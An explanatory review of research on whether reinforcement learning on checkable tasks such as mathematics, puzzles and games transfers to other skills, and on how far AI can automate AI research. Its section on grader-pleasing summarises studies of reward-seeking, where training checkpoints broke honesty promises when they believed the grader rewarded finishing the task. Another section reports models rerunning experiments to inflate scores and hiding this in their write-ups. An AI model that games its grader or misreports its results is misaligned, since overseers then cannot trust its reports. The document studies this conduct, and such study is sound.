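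In another type of puzzle, the solver must work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. Mathematics training raised the instruct model's score on these puzzles from 10.1% to 25.0%. This is better evidence of transfer, though the base model had scored 17.9% without any training.

Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, makes it easier to run such tests on many kinds of task. In the paper *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others. Practice on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Practice on logic raised its score on tasks such as continuing a pattern from 11.6% to 24.9%. But practice on algebra lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles written out as text,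 from 6.5% to 4.2%.

The researchers also trained two models on the library's mathematics puzzles and tested them on MATH, an established set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, which could easily be due to chance. Given the random-reward results for Qwen, the Llama result is probably a better guide to how much the models learned from the puzzles.

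### Training on several subjects at once

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can train a model on more kinds of task. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on all six domains usually did at least as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone. Each single-domain model was trained on 3,000 problems, and the combined model was trained on all 18,000, so adding the other domains did little harm.

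The team then trained models on the full set of 92,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.3% on 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best of three comparison models trained mainly on mathematics or science. On zebra puzzles it scored 39.4%, while none of the comparison models scored above 1%. Much of this lead comes from training on the same kinds of task as those in the tests.

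Two of the 17 tests were outside the six domains. On these, the 32-billion-parameter version tied with the best mathematics-focused rival on following instructions and led by 5.5 points on LiveBench, a mixed set of questions. But one mathematics-focused rival beat it on graduate-level science, 55.7% to 50.6%, even though Guru includes science questions. Training on a large amount of mathematics can therefore help more in another domain than a small amount of direct practice.

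Training on a mix of subjects can also leave a model worse at one of them than training on that subject alone. Li and colleagues got their best overall average, 56.6%, by training on mathematics, code and puzzles together, but that model scored 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

Most of these studies compare a trained model with its untrained version. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) also compares three kinds of training with each other. The GlyphBench collection has more than 360 game tasks that show the playing area as a grid of text characters. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, then tested all three copies and the original model on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems.

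| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

All three kinds of training helped, and training on the games helped slightly more than training on mathematics. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Each subject had only one training run, so mathematics could come out ahead in a second set of runs.

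The games also provided more varied training, because each one produced new situations throughout, while the mathematics problems stayed the same. If the mathematics run also lasted 100 updates, the model trained on each problem about 32 times. The mathematics run might have done better with thousands of different problems.

Reasoning Gym's games and grid puzzles resemble the training tasks, but that similarity doesn't explain the whole gain. On the 23 kinds of problem that were not games, the game-trained model improved from 48.5% to 58.1% with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

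Playing games made the model better at short, self-contained puzzles, but the researchers found no clear improvement in mathematics or software engineering, which are less similar to the games. On 183 problems from mathematics competitions, the game-trained model scored 78.4% and the original scored 78.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a harder version it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Chance could explain all three changes.

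### Whether forecasting practice helps with other problems

Training on forecasting might teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as starting from how often something usually happens or weighing conflicting evidence. The forecasting studies described earlier don't settle this because they focused on forecasts and calibration. The closest result is that OpenForecaster was better calibrated on science and factual questions, but this doesn't show that its answers improved.

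Researchers could use the GlyphBench design to compare how well training on forecasting, mathematics and code transfers to unrelated problems. They would train a separate copy of one model on each subject, with the same number of attempts. A fourth copy could train on forecasting questions with the outcomes shuffled. If it improved on the unrelated problems as much as the copy trained on real outcomes, the benefit would come from practice at writing answers, not from learning to forecast.

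### The gap between mathematics and office work in frontier models

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The leading models' results differ sharply between mathematics and ordinary professional work. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now find it too easy for their scores to distinguish them.

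Two months later, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

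The contrast shows that a model can master extremely hard mathematics and still do a job less well than a good employee. Two models with similar benchmark scores differed by 17 points on this kind of work, so such scores can be a poor guide to it. These results fit the idea that models improve most where answers are easy to check.

But the contrast doesn't measure transfer. Epoch tested finished models that developers had trained on much more than mathematics, and there are no versions without the mathematics training to compare them with. The mathematics training may have improved the models' office work considerably and still left it below Epoch's standard.

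The two tests also define success differently. A FrontierMath answer is either right or wrong, while Epoch's staff graded whole pieces of work by hand. A report can be mostly good and still have one flaw that an employer would not accept, so a model can average 82% without meeting the standard on any task. If Epoch repeats the test with later models, the results could show whether models are improving more slowly at office work than at mathematics or only started further behind.

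### Learning to please the grader

Along with useful skills, a model that trains on many graded tasks could learn to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, whatever the task. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. For example, a model might consider cheating on a programming test, expect the grader to detect it, and write honest code instead. The model is reward-seeking because it chose the honest code for the sake of its score, but it has not hacked the reward.

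A reward-seeker can therefore behave exactly as its developers want as long as the grader rewards that behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

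The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 and had not had the safety training that a released model would get.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
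|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's beliefs about the grader changed how often it broke its promise by 16 percentage points. By the late stage, the difference was 78 points. Most of that difference came from believing that the grader rewards honesty, because the late model already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents.

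The team also used documents about harmless preferences in programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' responses changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later models had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

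The evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run, and the effect varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained very differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to spread because it can earn high scores on many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

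For example, suppose a training run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each with its own successful trick. Each trick gets 1,000 updates, while a strategy that works on every task can get all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick gets only 10 updates, but the general strategy can still get 10,000. A toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that enough task variety lets reward-seeking win out even if the AI being trained is very unlikely to try it at first.

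The same reasoning applies to good general habits, such as checking one's work, so varied training could encourage both. Which spreads more may depend on what developers reward. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for traits such as truthfulness, following a similar experiment by OpenAI. The model showed these traits more often in subjects it had not practiced and did better on other tests of alignment. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, possibly because those models had less room to improve or needed better training data.

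## AI research as a domain with feedback: TasteVal and Epoch AI's tests

A model that is good at AI research could help build a better model, which could then do the same. Whether feedback can drive this loop depends on how much of AI research can be checked quickly and reliably. Recent tests suggest that the best models already design experiments more efficiently than experts when there is a clear score to improve. They do much worse when they have to invent a method or answer an open question.

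### Where AI research has quick checks

Developers can use a quick check to train a model, and the trained model can use it again while it works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the second use in large software engineering (SWE) projects. The model writes tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and repeats this for as long as it makes progress. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test usually exposes it. The tests can also be wrong, but several copies of the model can write them separately and keep improving them.

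The post describes a trial of this in early 2026 on two projects that would take people roughly 3 to 30 years of labor. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. The same setup made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on a hard AI research task, which was also easy to check but involved something that people had already optimized. Although tests could reject bad ideas, the models had trouble finding good ones and choosing among them, so they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

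Redwood Research also thinks that little of today's AI research is as easy to check as those software projects. The table gives some examples.

| Task | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program that already works | Compare its output and running time with the original's | Unusual inputs |
| Improve the prompts or scaffold around a model | Score the result on a cheap benchmark | Differences between the benchmark and real use |
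| Improve the training of a small model | Measure its loss (how badly it predicts text) after a short run | Whether the change also helps a large model |
| Build tasks for reinforcement learning | Try out the task and its checker | Flaws that a model in training could exploit |
| Choose a research question | None | |

### TasteVal: designing experiments with a clear score

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two. Its eight tasks range from choosing training text for a language model to making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one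 H100, a processor widely used for AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same coding agent and the same limits, and took the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours

The multiplier is 2 if the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

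The models' final scores have risen more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. A small lead in score can produce a large multiplier because progress usually slows toward the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that is 11% ahead at every point reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. The three-month doubling time therefore measures savings in computing and doesn't mean the models' results get twice as good every three months.

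The results also depend on a good check. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program could score in minutes with little noise. In another experiment, on four of the tasks, they hid the scoring method and the validation data from two models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores. But both multipliers fell by about half, which suggests that the quick check helped considerably.

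None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one, and 8% substantially changed a known method. The lack of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish the models from the experts, and TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models can invent.

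One weakness of Claude Fable 5.1 was that it rarely repeated experiments, which made it more likely to mistake random variation for progress. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

### Epoch AI's test: inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, without internet access. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper the models had not seen, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO turns messages such as error reports into detailed feedback, so a model learns more from each failed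 attempt than it does with ordinary RLVR, which uses only a score.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training down, and the part of it that met the test's rules achieved only 15% at similar running times. The method also seems to have relied on earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, according to Epoch's full report (Owen, 2026), and Owen and Bye count this as a failure to improve.

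Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although both had recognized in their reasoning that this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Rerunning a method and reporting only the best score inflates the result even if every individual score is genuine. If chance moves a method's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Forecasting scores are noisy too, but a forecaster can't rerun an election and keep the best result.

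Epoch also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so the models had difficulty both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The test involved only one invention, and Epoch chose one that had worked. Most research ideas fail, so a competent human researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have fallen short of SDPO too. The misleading write-ups are a more serious problem for a self-improvement loop, because a system that builds on its own inflated results will pursue methods that don't work.

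### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent research tasks with no score to work toward. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed Claude's results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

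The agents completed all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects with different software and failed in nearly all the same ways.

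The failures occurred even though the agents received feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A model can usually repair the problem that a failed software test reveals, but it may need a new plan when the criticism is that the data can't answer the question.

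The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other readers. But Opus 4.8's performance on TasteVal suggests that the type of task also mattered a lot. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was not clearly worse than the best experts. TasteVal supplied the question, the data and the measure of success, whereas the agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to work out for itself what would count as a good answer.

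Training a model to make such choices is hard because even experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Developers could train a model on such preferences, but its feedback would be opinion rather than a check against fact.

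### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Experiments provide a check against fact, but they are expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate the cost of using only real results to train a model to propose better experiments. One run on a small language model (486 million parameters) takes about 45 GPU-hours. A modest reinforcement learning run would need results for 25,600 proposals, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours, costing over $16 million. Testing one proposal for every attempt R1-Zero made at its training problems would take about 240 million GPU-hours.

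Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these experiments with predictions. It uses one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, reads a record of real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. The gain from a proposal is

gain = loss with the standard recipe − loss with the proposed change

and the predicted gain serves as the main part of the reward. The researchers started with 100 real experiments. At three points during training, they ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol currently rated highest and added the results to its record, which brought the total to 200.

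They tested the trained model by running its proposals on tasks it had not practiced. The table shows the results for ordinary, token-by-token language models. Gains are measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results to read | 6.2 | 29.6% |
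| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained model's average gain was almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results. But it did better in only 52% of the test situations, so its lead comes from much larger gains in some of them.

New experimental results kept GPT-6 Sol's predictions useful. Lin and colleagues measured how often the model could tell which of two proposals would work better, a task where guessing is right half the time. When its record included only the first 100 experiments, its accuracy fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 at the end, worse than guessing. When new results were added regularly, its accuracy was still 0.61.

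Accuracy can fall below one half because training favors proposals that the predictor gets wrong. One change to how the NanoChat models learn had a predicted benefit of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but its real effect was −1.46. In the version with the fixed record, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the training proposals for NanoChat. In the other version, the researchers ran the experiment, GPT-6 Sol received the bad result, and the share fell to 8%. Models trained on their own majority votes also learn to exploit mistakes in their feedback, but no experiment corrects those mistakes.

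The choice of experiments seems to matter. When the researchers tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Even a version that started with 200 real results and never added any did better, at 14.8. Lin and colleagues think that random tests can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce, though some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

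LM2LM is still some way from improving itself, because its proposals changed small models, not the 27-billion-parameter model that wrote them. But it depends on predicting how experiments will turn out, and models are getting better at this. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments. The latest models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows.

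### How experiments limit the loop

Faster thinking and coding can save only limited time if a researcher still has to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on thinking and coding and 60 on experiments that must run one after another. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the project still takes 60.4 days, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law: the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by members of the team behind the two-paper study, uses it to argue that bottlenecks could keep AI progress from becoming explosive.

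Better research taste would relax this limit, because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applied to the same project, the experiments would take 26 days instead of 60, and the whole project would be almost four times as fast. More processors can't fully substitute for taste, because they allow more experiments at once but not more rounds in which one result guides the next experiment.

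The limit is tightest for large models. A change that lowers the loss of a small model may do nothing for a model thousands of times larger, and only an expensive run can show whether it helps. If that run takes a month, a laboratory can learn from at most 12 in a row each year. Redwood Research notes that developers generally can't use reinforcement learning to train a model on experiments as expensive as those it would run in real use. Developers would have to rely on the model's judgment carrying over from cheap experiments to expensive ones.

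### Arguments about speed

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for rapid self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the last, any number of doublings will fit into 60 months. If each takes 25% longer, the fifth alone will take about 29 months. Whether doublings get shorter or longer depends on whether better AI researchers speed up progress more than harder problems and slow experiments hold it back.

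Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. Improving research taste was then enough to make successive doublings faster in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.

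They also tried an economic model, in which the outcome depended on how much of the work people still did. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress in algorithms would sustain itself under most of the assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

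In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for the parts of AI research that can be checked quickly. Lean can check a model's proof without a training run, but many ideas in AI research need one to test them.

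In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In early 2026, Redwood Research estimated a slightly under 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. These forecasts concern different events, but in both, very fast progress has a substantial chance without being the most likely outcome.

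Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from better algorithms. This supports the idea that AI researchers could speed up progress without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms are better.

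METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Even a doubled pace wouldn't show that each further doubling will come sooner.

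Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to get more evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one such experiment, in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A program's running time is easy to measure, so the pilot can't show whether the newer model would save as much time on research whose results can't be checked quickly.
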